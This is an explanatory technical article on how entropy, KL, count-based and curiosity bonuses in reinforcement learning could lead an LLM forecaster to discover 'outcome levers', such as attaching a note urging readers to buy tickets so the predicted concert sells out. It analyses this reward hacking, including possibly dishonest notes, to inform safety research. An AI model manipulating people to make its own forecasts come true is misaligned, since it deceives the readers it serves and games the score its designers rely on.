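# Exploration bonuses and the discovery of actions that change the outcome being predicted

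## Forecasters trained by reward, and actions that change the outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and updating its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to forecasting. A language model reads about an open question, such as whether a government will lift a tariff by March, and states a probability. It receives a higher score the closer that probability is to what happened.

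Training by reward reinforces only the actions a model takes during training, so the model can miss actions that would score very well. Engineers therefore often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying actions other than the ones it usually takes. They usually do this in the hope of making the model more capable. For a forecaster, the wider range of actions may include some that change the event it is forecasting, and some of those earn more reward than any honest forecast could.

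### How reward changes a model

A model's *policy* is its probability distribution over everything it could write or do in response to a given input. The model samples from this distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A *rollout* is one complete reply, including any searches or other actions the model takes before answering. The *reward* is the rollout's numerical score.

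A reward of 0.75 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training works with a comparison. The *advantage* of a rollout is how much better it scored than the average of some reference group. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, sampled eight rollouts for every question and subtracted the group's mean reward from each one. Rollouts above the mean became more likely, rollouts below it less likely. The general rule, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step, is the policy gradient:

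$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,A(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ a rollout, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ the expected reward. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ makes that rollout more likely. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

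The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over rollouts that the current policy produces, so a reply that turns up once in a million tries has almost no weight in the update, however large its advantage would be. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting runs used 200 training steps, a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per question, which makes 51,200 rollouts if the batch size counts questions. A behaviour's *starting probability* is the rate at which the untrained model produces it. If that rate stayed the same throughout such a run, a behaviour with a starting probability of one in ten thousand would appear about five times. At one in a million, there is a 95% chance that it would never appear.

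### What the Brier score pays for

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, and this is the usual baseline for no skill.

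Reinforcement learning maximises, so the score needs its sign turned round. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) paid its model $-(p-y)^2$. Adding 1 gives

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

which runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to read. The extra 1 has no effect on learning, because it lifts every rollout's reward and the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the advantages where they were.

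The Brier score is *strictly proper*: a forecaster maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability, and by nothing else. If the event has probability $q$, the expected reward for stating $p$ is

$$1-(p-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The first subtracted term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero when $p=q$. The second is the event's uncertainty. It is largest for a coin flip, where even a forecaster who reports the correct probability earns only 0.75 on average, and it shrinks towards zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to happen.

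A forecaster can legitimately reduce the second penalty by finding out more. An event that looks like a coin flip from the headlines may look close to settled after an hour of reading. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this, letting it search and read dated news before it reported a forecast. The paper split the model's shortfall from the ideal forecast into an information gap (evidence it failed to find) and a reporting gap (a badly chosen number given the evidence it had).

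A forecaster that pushes the event towards certainty lowers $q(1-q)$ just as good research does, and earns the same reward. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because properness is defined for a given $q$ and compares only the possible values of $p$. Ye and colleagues' analysis of the training update likewise assumes that, given the evidence, the model's reports are independent of the outcome. This is reasonable for their data, since all their training questions had already resolved, but it fails as soon as a report can reach the people who decide the event.

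### A forecaster that may attach a note

Suppose a model has to forecast whether a concert will sell out, and the chance is 50% given the evidence. The model may attach a short note to its forecast, which readers see while tickets are still on sale. Most notes don't affect ticket sales. But a note saying that tickets are going fast and readers should buy today persuades enough people to buy that the chance rises to 95%.

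That note is an *outcome lever*, an action the learner can take that changes the event its score depends on, rather than improving its forecast of that event. The expected rewards follow from the formula above.

| | States 50% | States 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No note (event has a 50% chance) | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Note (event has a 95% chance) | 0.75 | 0.95 |

In the left-hand column, a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens, so adding the note without changing the forecast gains nothing. Making the bold forecast without the note loses 0.20. Only doing both increases the reward, so a model that habitually gives an honest 50% and writes no note has to depart from that habit in two ways in one rollout before training has anything to reinforce. The change in forecast can be small, since stating 60% with the note already earns about 0.83, against 0.74 without it. In a language model, the two changes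 may also occur together fairly naturally, because the model writes its probability after its own note and may raise the number to fit.

Suppose one such rollout is in a group of eight, and the other seven forecast 50% and include no note. If the concert sells out, the rollout with the note earns a reward just under 1, the group mean is 0.78, and the rollout's advantage is about +0.22, so the update makes both the note and the higher forecast more likely. One time in twenty, the concert doesn't sell out despite the note. The advantage is then −0.57, and the update makes both much less likely. The average advantage is about +0.18, so on balance training favours including the note.

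The assumption that readers respond to forecasts has some experimental support. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants dealt repeatedly with an AI system that predicted their choices. Participants behaved differently depending on what it predicted, and this changed the accuracy of its predictions even though the system followed a fixed policy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys *performative prediction*, in which a published forecast affects the thing it predicts and can make the forecast come true or prove false. In such cases, the stated probability itself influences the outcome. The concert example separates the number from the note to show the benefits and drawbacks of each.

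A prediction that changes the outcome can be beneficial, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake. The concert note is a problem because the designers wanted a forecast, not a sales campaign. A response that earns high reward without doing the intended task is usually called a *reward hack*. According to *SimHack* (2026), which studies models that learn from automatically checked tasks, reinforcement learning can discover hacks that are rare at the start and then amplify them quickly. The paper defines the *onset* of a hack as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts contain it, a definition that is also useful for forecasters.

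### Recorded answers and live outcomes

Whether a lever can pay at all depends on where the training data come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as learning from externally chosen examples in place of the model's own rollouts. If the recorded answers contain no notes urging people to buy tickets, nothing in the training favours writing one. (If they do contain such notes, the model will learn to copy them, but as imitation, with no regard to whether they worked.)

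A model that learns from reward generates its own examples, and the result of each rollout feeds back into its policy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that reward-based training may alter the intermediate actions a forecaster takes before it answers, as well as the answer itself. Writing a note is one of these intermediate actions.

The model must generate its own replies while the outcome is still open, but in most published work on training forecasters the outcome is already settled. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions, with the model sampling its own reasoning throughout. But they had generated every question and settled every outcome before training began, and the separate system that determined the outcomes never saw a forecast. Attaching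 the concert note in such a run could not change the recorded outcome, so it would bring no extra reward and training would favour it only by chance.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting model on real events. At eight each evening, the system collects questions due to resolve the next day, and the model searches the web and states its probabilities. About a day later, the system looks up what happened, computes the rewards and updates the model. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts. The method also meets one of the two conditions for rewarding an action that changes the outcome, which is that the event is still undecided when the model acts. The other condition is that the model has a way to affect the event, such as through readers who see the note in time.

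All rollouts for one question share one real outcome, which affects how strongly training would reinforce a lever. If readers see the notes from the whole group of eight, a single effective note fills the concert for every rollout. While notes are rare, this hardly matters, because the rollout that writes the note and forecasts 95% still scores better than the other seven, which forecast 50%. Once most groups contain a note, a rollout without one can forecast 95% and score just as well, so training reinforces writing the note less strongly. This weakening doesn't occur in a simulator with a separate copy of the world for each rollout, because each note affects only the outcome of the rollout that wrote it.

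### Present, revealed, pursued

Comparing 0.95 with 0.75 shows that the best possible policy in the concert example uses the note, but not that any actual training run would arrive at that policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better or by changing who its users are, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict.

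An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. For the recommender, this is true if some users are easier to predict than others. The incentive is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour at a rate above chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A recommender whose learning algorithm ignores the later effects of its choices may never learn that a recommendation today can lead to a more predictable audience next month. The incentive is *pursued* if the learner does perform the behaviour. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, because another behaviour scores higher, or sometimes because of bad luck in training.

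Hiding incentives from a model is common and often useful. In ordinary machine learning, a model would score better on its final test by memorising the test answers, so researchers keep the test set away from it during training. This hides the incentive without removing it. Krueger and colleagues worry that engineers may not know what is hiding an incentive, and so may reveal it through a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm. In small test environments, they found changes that revealed incentives even though the performance measure stayed the same.

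For the concert forecaster, the incentive to write the note is present whenever readers respond and the outcome is still open. Whether it is revealed depends on the learning algorithm and its data, which must include rollouts that combine the note with a raised forecast, and outcomes that differ as a result. Whether the forecaster then pursues it depends on how often that combination occurs in a finite run, and on whether the resulting updates persist through all the others. An analysis of the optimal policy shows only whether the incentive is present. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Everitt and others, which focused on identifying the incentives that are present.

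Exploration bonuses bear on the other two. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more actions. Count-based and curiosity bonuses reward novelty or surprise, and are forms of *intrinsic reward*, which is computed from the learner's own experience. Engineers add these bonuses to make models more capable, and none of them explicitly rewards influence on events. It is still an open question whether they nonetheless lead a forecaster to pursue an existing incentive to influence events. No published experiment seems to have varied such a bonus and counted how often a forecaster learned to influence the events it predicts, so the case has to rest on the mathematics of the bonuses and on evidence from similar problems.

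## What an entropy bonus does to rare actions

The entropy bonus is the simplest way to widen what a model tries, because it can be computed from the policy's probabilities without any record of past experience. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy has an exact formula, which gives the share of responses that would contain an outcome lever, for any size of bonus, if training ran to completion.

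### The best policy under an entropy bonus

The *entropy* of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability over responses:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

With natural logarithms, a policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among 1,000 responses has an entropy of about 6.9. Training with an entropy bonus maximises expected reward plus $\tau$ times entropy,

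$$J_\tau(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \tau H(\pi),$$

where $r(a)$ is the expected reward of response $a$ and $\tau$ sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$, which is $r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a) - \tau$, must therefore have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

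$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)/\tau}}.$$

Under this formula, every response keeps a probability above zero. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, count this as a strength. They give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A policy that always opens the left jar may never find the cookie, while a policy with some randomness is certain to find it eventually. The same guarantee applies to an action that changes the outcome being predicted.

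Suppose the concert forecaster has 1,000 possible responses. Of these, 999 are honest and each earns 0.75 on average. The other, the lever, combines the sales note with a forecast of 95% and earns 0.95. At the optimum, the lever is $e^{0.20/\tau}$ times as likely as any single honest response.

| Entropy coefficient $\tau$ | Lever's probability relative to one honest response | Lever's share of all responses |
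|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 5% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 times | 96% |

A policy that chose uniformly at random would use the lever 0.1% of the time. A large entropy bonus keeps the lever in the training data at nearly three times that rate, but also stops it from dominating. The policy uses the lever more than half the time only when the bonus is small, with $\tau$ below about 0.029. At that threshold, the lever's extra 0.20 of reward equals the entropy bonus for choosing uniformly among the other 999 actions.

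An engineer who wants wide exploration early and a nearly deterministic policy at the end may lower $\tau$ during training. In this example, if $\tau$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 slowly enough for the policy to keep up, the lever's share rises from 0.3% to 96%. The early phase supplies rollouts that contain the lever, and the later phase shrinks the entropy bonus that kept its share low. A run at 0.02 throughout has the same optimum, but it may settle on honest behavior before it ever samples the lever.

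The shares also depend on how many responses contain a working lever. If ten of the 1,000 contained one, perhaps because the note works in ten different wordings, their combined share at $\tau = 0.05$ would be 36% instead of 5%.

### Staying close to a reference model

The example is artificial in one important way, which is that every alternative to the lever is a sensible forecast. A real language model can produce vastly more gibberish than sense, and an entropy bonus pays as much for variety in gibberish as for variety in forecasts. Engineers can avoid this by penalising distance from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the objective becomes

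$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The same derivation as before gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model chooses uniformly among all responses.

Suppose the reference model uses the lever once in a million responses and otherwise gives honest forecasts worth 0.75. At $\beta = 0.05$ the optimal policy uses the lever about once in 18,000 responses. At 0.02 the share is about 2%, and at 0.01 it is 99.8%. The policy uses the lever more than half the time when $\beta$ is below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the odds against the lever, here about 0.0145. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, making the lever a thousand times rarer would lower it by only a third, to about 0.0097.

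For any two responses, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds. In the concert example, a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 with or without the note, so if the reference model attaches a note to one in 500 of its 50% forecasts, the optimal policy does the same. Likewise, if a truthful note and a false one sell equally many tickets, the optimal policy keeps whatever preference the reference model had between them, so the penalty itself does not discourage dishonesty.

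*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this property as a baseline for studying faulty automatic checkers. Wrong answers that a checker accepts earn the same reward as correct ones, so at the optimum their share of the accepted answers should not change. A very small language model trained on single-digit multiplication departed from this baseline. The model uses one set of parameters for all questions, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question also makes it more likely on others. Training on questions where the checker rejects that answer makes it less likely again. A wrong answer accepted on only one question generally became rarer than in the starting model, while one accepted on every question stayed about as common or became more common, depending on the learning rate. When each question had its own parameters, the number of questions on which an answer was accepted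 made almost no difference.

By the same reasoning, training on tariff questions would discourage a note that sells concert tickets but doesn't help with tariff forecasts, because forecasting 95% on an even chance loses reward. If an action worked on most questions, training on nearly all of them would reinforce it. The optimum formula treats each question separately, so it shows neither effect.

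### Randomness one token at a time

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in practice engineers apply the entropy bonus to each token's distribution. They can also raise the *sampling temperature* $T$. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling program divides these scores by $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This makes each token's chance proportional to $\pi^{1/T}$, so at $T=1$ the model samples from its own policy. If one of two options has a 5% chance, a temperature of about 1.33 raises it to 10%. Changing the temperature changes which rollouts training can learn from, but it doesn't add a reward for variety as an entropy bonus does.

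*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral trained its first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For the smaller of the two, Mistral chose a temperature of 1.0 because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave incoherent text.

Randomness at each token does little to help a model find a lever that needs several coordinated choices. To use the concert lever, the model must make at least five choices. It has to add a note, address it to buyers, claim that tickets are running out, urge people to buy today, and raise the forecast. If each choice has a 5% chance and they are independent, all five occur together about 3 times in 10 million. Doubling each chance to 10% makes the combination 32 times as common, but that is still only one in 100,000.

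The extra randomness affects every other token too. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the response, and the change that doubles the chances of the five useful choices doubles this chance as well. The share of 1,000-token responses without such a mistake then falls from 37% to 14%, and mistake-free responses with the lever become 12 times as common instead of 32. At about 3,500 tokens the gain disappears, and in longer responses the added randomness makes a working lever rarer. This calculation overstates the damage, since models can recover from some mistakes. But it also treats the five choices as independent, when a model that has just written that tickets are running out is much more likely to urge people to buy.

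Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, explain why entropy bonuses are fragile in long responses. One of the models they study has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, of which, on average, fewer than five have more than a one-in-a-million chance of coming next. Nearly all the entropy still available therefore comes from tokens that make no sense in context. The bonus also applies once per token, so it grows with the length of the response. At a coefficient of 0.05, a response of 4,096 tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary would collect a bonus of about 2,400, while a correct answer typically earns 1. (If the training program averages over tokens instead of adding them up, the bonus is about 0.6.)

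When Hu and colleagues trained with the entropy bonus at 0.05, the policy degraded into choosing tokens almost uniformly. They also prove a lower bound on the total pressure that the entropy term places on rare tokens, but they acknowledge that this bound is a diagnostic, not a measure of the actual update. In a standard language model, the push on each token's score is multiplied by that token's probability, so the push on any single rare token is tiny at first. The failed run is better evidence of instability than the bound, and it suggests that a forecaster trained with a large per-token bonus would mostly produce nonsense, with very few additional sales notes.

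Hu and colleagues instead create variety between whole responses. During training, half of the 16 rollouts for each question include a line saying that the model is using a particular random seed, for example a number from 1 to 10. The objective rewards the model for being confident within each seed and adds a mild entropy bonus on the rollouts without one. On a set of competition maths problems, the method improved accuracy by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points over the same training without it.

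This kind of variety could matter much more for levers. Suppose that under one seed in ten, each of the five choices occurs half the time, and that under the other seeds none of them occurs. Each choice still occurs in 5% of responses overall, but all five occur together in 0.3%, which is 10,000 times as often as when they were independent. Hu and colleagues tested only maths and coding, where nothing the model writes can change the correct answer. It is unknown whether seeds would group a lever's parts together in this way.

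### Entropy collapse and the clipping limit

Without countermeasures, training often reduces entropy too quickly. Researchers call a sharp early fall *entropy collapse*, because the model settles on a few habits and stops trying alternatives. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, discuss an approximation from earlier work for the change in entropy after one update:

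$$H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the responses with the highest advantages were already likely, and rises when they were unlikely. An action that changes the outcome being predicted, if it starts out less likely than the usual honest responses, would therefore raise entropy when training first reinforces it and lower entropy once it becomes habitual. The entropy curve would look much the same if the model had discovered a better way to reason.

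Rastogi and colleagues tried an entropy bonus to counter collapse and abandoned it. Entropy fell despite the bonus when a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on maths, but rose excessively with the same coefficient on a mixture of maths and code. This suggests that the amount of exploration depends heavily on the data as well as on $\tau$, whereas the worked example assumes that an engineer can get a known amount by choosing $\tau$ alone.

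Rastogi and colleagues changed the *clipping limit* instead. After each batch of rollouts, the training program compares every token's new probability with its old one, and stops pushing the probability up once the ratio of new to old passes this limit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the limit was 1.2, so a token at 50% could rise to 60% in one update, but a token at 1% could rise only to 1.2%. Rastogi and colleagues raised the limit to between 1.26 and 1.28 for their larger model, and to 1.3 for the smaller one, whose responses had much lower entropy at the start. The higher limits kept entropy up on the maths data and let it fall on the mixture.

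If each update multiplied a token's probability by exactly the limit, the token would need 22 updates to grow from 1% to 50% at a limit of 1.2, and 16 at 1.28. A higher limit therefore lets a rare choice spread faster once the model has sampled it and it has scored well. The higher limit doesn't introduce new choices itself, but it keeps entropy up, which makes the model more likely to sample rare choices later. Rastogi and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, because their policy moved far from the reference model anyway and keeping a copy of that model used computing power. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the optimal policy in the concert example uses the lever every time.

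Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by giving a 7-billion-parameter maths model random rewards, in effect a coin flip for each response. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Yet clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in this model, and they estimated that the unclipped learning signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. Clipping changed how widely the policy spread its probability but provided almost no information about which responses were good.

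In the same mathematical analysis, random rewards without clipping can make the policy more or less even, depending on the starting policy. With two options, they tend to bring the probabilities closer together if one option already has more than about 82%, and to push them further apart otherwise.

Entropy was also a poor guide to performance in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy improved in some runs as entropy rose and in others as it fell. An 8-billion-parameter model without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a maths benchmark within 100 steps, then broke down at around step 150. These runs suggest that an engineer can't infer from entropy whether a model is exploring usefully. They don't show how often a lever would appear, because random rewards can't favour one consistently.

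Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy without rewarding the policy for having more of it. They add a term to the advantage of each sampled token:

$$A_t^{\text{shaped}} = A_t + \min\!\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that token. Training treats it as a constant, so the bonus puts no direct pressure on the model to raise it. Cheng and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2, which limits the bonus to half the size of the original advantage, so a negative advantage can move closer to zero but never become positive. They were motivated by a finding that behaviours rare in the original model, such as unusual solution methods, tend to appear where entropy is high.

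A lever would probably appear at such points too. Shaping would strengthen each update in its favour by up to 50% when it scored well, and weaken the penalty by up to 50% when it failed. This addition would shrink as the model became more confident, but the formula doesn't reward the model for keeping some probability on honest alternatives. An ordinary entropy bonus large enough to matter does reward this, so it limits the lever's probability, whereas shaping sets no such limit.

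### Entropy as a hedge against a wrong reward

The ceiling is the basis of an argument that entropy bonuses make training safer. A policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response does badly if that score was a mistake, while a policy that spreads its probability loses only part of its reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) makes this precise with an opponent who sees the policy and then picks, from a limited set, the reward function that gives it the lowest score. The paper proves that, for a suitable set, the policy's score against this opponent is exactly its reward plus entropy. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) reaches a similar result for a broader class of penalties, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022)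 works out which changes of reward the KL penalty protects against.

How much protection this gives depends on how wrong the reward is. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the designers intended. For a finite number of responses and an entropy coefficient $\tau$, the result implies

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\tilde r(a) \;\ge\; J_\tau(\pi) - \tau\log\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau}.$$

The last term grows when the training reward is far too high for even one response, as it is in the concert example. Suppose the designers would have scored the sales note at 0 and every honest forecast at 0.75, as before.

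| Entropy coefficient $\tau$ | Lever's share | Average score under the intended reward | Minimum guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The hedge works almost perfectly at an entropy coefficient of 0.2 but is worthless at 0.02, which fits Eysenbach and Levine's warning that only relatively large coefficients give robustness. In one of their simulations, a robot arm pushed a puck towards a goal, and the researchers shifted the puck partway through. Only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with the larger shifts. They also tested changes of reward on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary training did well on the original reward and badly on the worst-case one, while training with an entropy bonus did well on both. But they drew the worst-case reward from the set that their theorem covers,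 which excludes the kind of large reduction in one action's reward that an outcome lever may need.

The example also makes the hedge look better than it might be elsewhere, because its 999 alternatives are all good forecasts. In a language model, an entropy bonus of that strength might spread probability over gibberish instead. A KL penalty avoids this problem, and it hedges well against overrated responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model gives the lever a probability of one in a million, the average score under the intended reward is 0.73 at $\beta = 0.02$ but 0.002 at $\beta = 0.01$.

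The protection also depends on how people use the model after training. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) observe that many researchers train with an entropy bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of the policy. The lever is the most likely response at every value of $\tau$ in the table, so a forecaster that always gave its most likely response would use the lever every time, even after training at $\tau = 0.2$.

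Lowering the temperature has a milder version of the same effect. If temperature applied to whole responses, sampling at $T$ would be equivalent to multiplying $\tau$ by $T$. At the temperature of 0.7 that Rastogi and colleagues used for evaluation, the lever's share would rise from 5% to 23% for a policy at the $\tau = 0.05$ optimum. Language models apply temperature to each token separately, so their figure would differ, but a policy that rarely used the lever during training could still use it much more often afterwards.

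## What count-based and curiosity rewards add

An entropy bonus depends only on the policy's current probabilities, so it is the same for a response the model has tried many times and an equally likely one it has never tried. Count-based and curiosity rewards use the model's past experience to distinguish the two, so they can lead it to actions that added randomness would almost never produce. Whether any of those actions change the outcome being predicted depends largely on whether the bonus measures novelty in the model's own text or in what happens in the world afterwards.

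### Counting what the learner has tried

The classic count-based rule is for a learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions. In round $t$, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat R_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}}.$$

Here $\hat R_t(a)$ is the average reward the action has earned so far, and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. The second term is larger for actions the learner has tried only a few times, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of their reward. According to *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), the amount by which this rule's total reward falls short of always choosing the best action grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

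An untried action has an infinite bonus, so in the concert example the rule tries all 1,000 responses once before repeating any. It will therefore find the lever within 1,000 rollouts, whereas uniform random sampling would miss it 37% of the time. But the rule is slow to concentrate its rollouts on the lever. After 51,200 rollouts, it would have used the lever about 106 times and each honest response about 51 times. The bonus for an honest response would still be about 0.65, much larger than the 0.20 difference in reward.

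In a game or a conversation, an action's effect depends on the situation, so researchers count pairs of situation $s$ and action $a$ and add a bonus to the reward:

$$r^{\text{total}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

The hundredth visit earns a tenth of the bonus for the first. If the situations are images or long texts, though, almost none of them repeats exactly. *Pseudo-counts* deal with this by replacing the table of counts with a density model, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. This model estimates how probable an observation is, given the earlier ones. Suppose it gives an observation probability $\rho$ before training on it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards. Treating these as the frequencies $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ and solving for $N$ gives

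$$N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

One more example of something familiar barely changes the estimate, so its pseudo-count is high.

If a forecaster's bonus counts only its own responses, a new note earns the same bonus whether or not it sells tickets. Also counting the sales figures that follow gives a larger bonus to notes with unusual effects.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded game-playing agents for actions whose results they predicted badly. Alongside the policy, they trained a forward model that takes the current observation and the action and predicts the next observation. It works with features $\phi(s)$, a short numerical description of each observation, and the intrinsic reward is its squared error:

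$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. As the forward model learns what an action does, its error falls and the action stops earning a bonus.

To obtain the features, Pathak and colleagues trained another network to infer which action the agent had taken from the observations before and after it. They wanted features that describe what the agent can control or what can affect it, and leave out the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. Ticket sales that respond to a forecaster's notes are something it can control, so this method could keep them in view. (But if the observation includes the note itself, the network can infer the action from the text and has no need to represent sales.)

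Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty without predicting the next observation. They gave a neural network $g$ random parameters and never trained it. A second network $\hat g$ learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent visits, and the bonus is the remaining error,

$$r^{i}(x) = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

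The error is small for observations similar to earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones, so the agent favours the unfamiliar ones, as *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes. With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, without human demonstrations.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone did not reach it in any trial, whereas agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. A bonus can therefore teach an agent to do reliably what it would never try in ordinary training. The maze's layout helped because each room on the way was new to the agent and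 so earned a bonus, but an agent learning to pull a lever may find no such intermediate steps.

### The noisy television

Prediction error doesn't always fall with experience. If an agent watches a television showing random static, it can never learn to predict the next image, so it can keep earning a curiosity reward without exploring anything else. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

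In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. They explain that even a perfect model can't predict random results, so its expected error stays high and the agent seeks out the most random ones. Features that describe only what the agent controls don't solve the problem, because the agent does control when the picture changes.

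An early remedy was to reward prediction errors only if they shrink over time. Static then earns nothing, because practice doesn't improve the predictions. A working sales note would still earn a bonus until the model had learned its effect.

### Curiosity against a forecasting score

The remote control attracts a curious agent because it makes events less predictable, while a forecasting score rewards events that are more predictable. Suppose the concert forecaster also earns a curiosity reward equal to the error of a separate model that predicts whether the concert will sell out. If this model predicts $m$ and the true chance is $q$, its expected squared error is

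$$(q-m)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term shrinks as the model learns. The second is the event's own uncertainty, which the Brier reward subtracts.

| | Brier reward for the best forecast | Curiosity model's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Note, effect still unknown to the curiosity model | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Note, effect known to the curiosity model | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This curiosity reward is never higher for the note than for the alternative. It is equal at first, then 0.20 lower. It would be higher for a note that made a fairly safe prediction doubtful. For example, if a rumour of cancellation cut the concert's chance of selling out from 90% to 50%, the expected error would rise from 0.09 to 0.41, and would still be 0.25 after the model had learned the rumour's effect.

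If the forecaster earns its Brier reward plus $\lambda$ times the curiosity reward, the expected total for the best forecast, once the curiosity model is accurate, is

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,q(1-q).$$

Making the event more certain still increases the total reward unless $\lambda$ is at least 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01, the weight Burda and colleagues gave curiosity in a test on five Atari games, would offset only 1% of the gain from the note.

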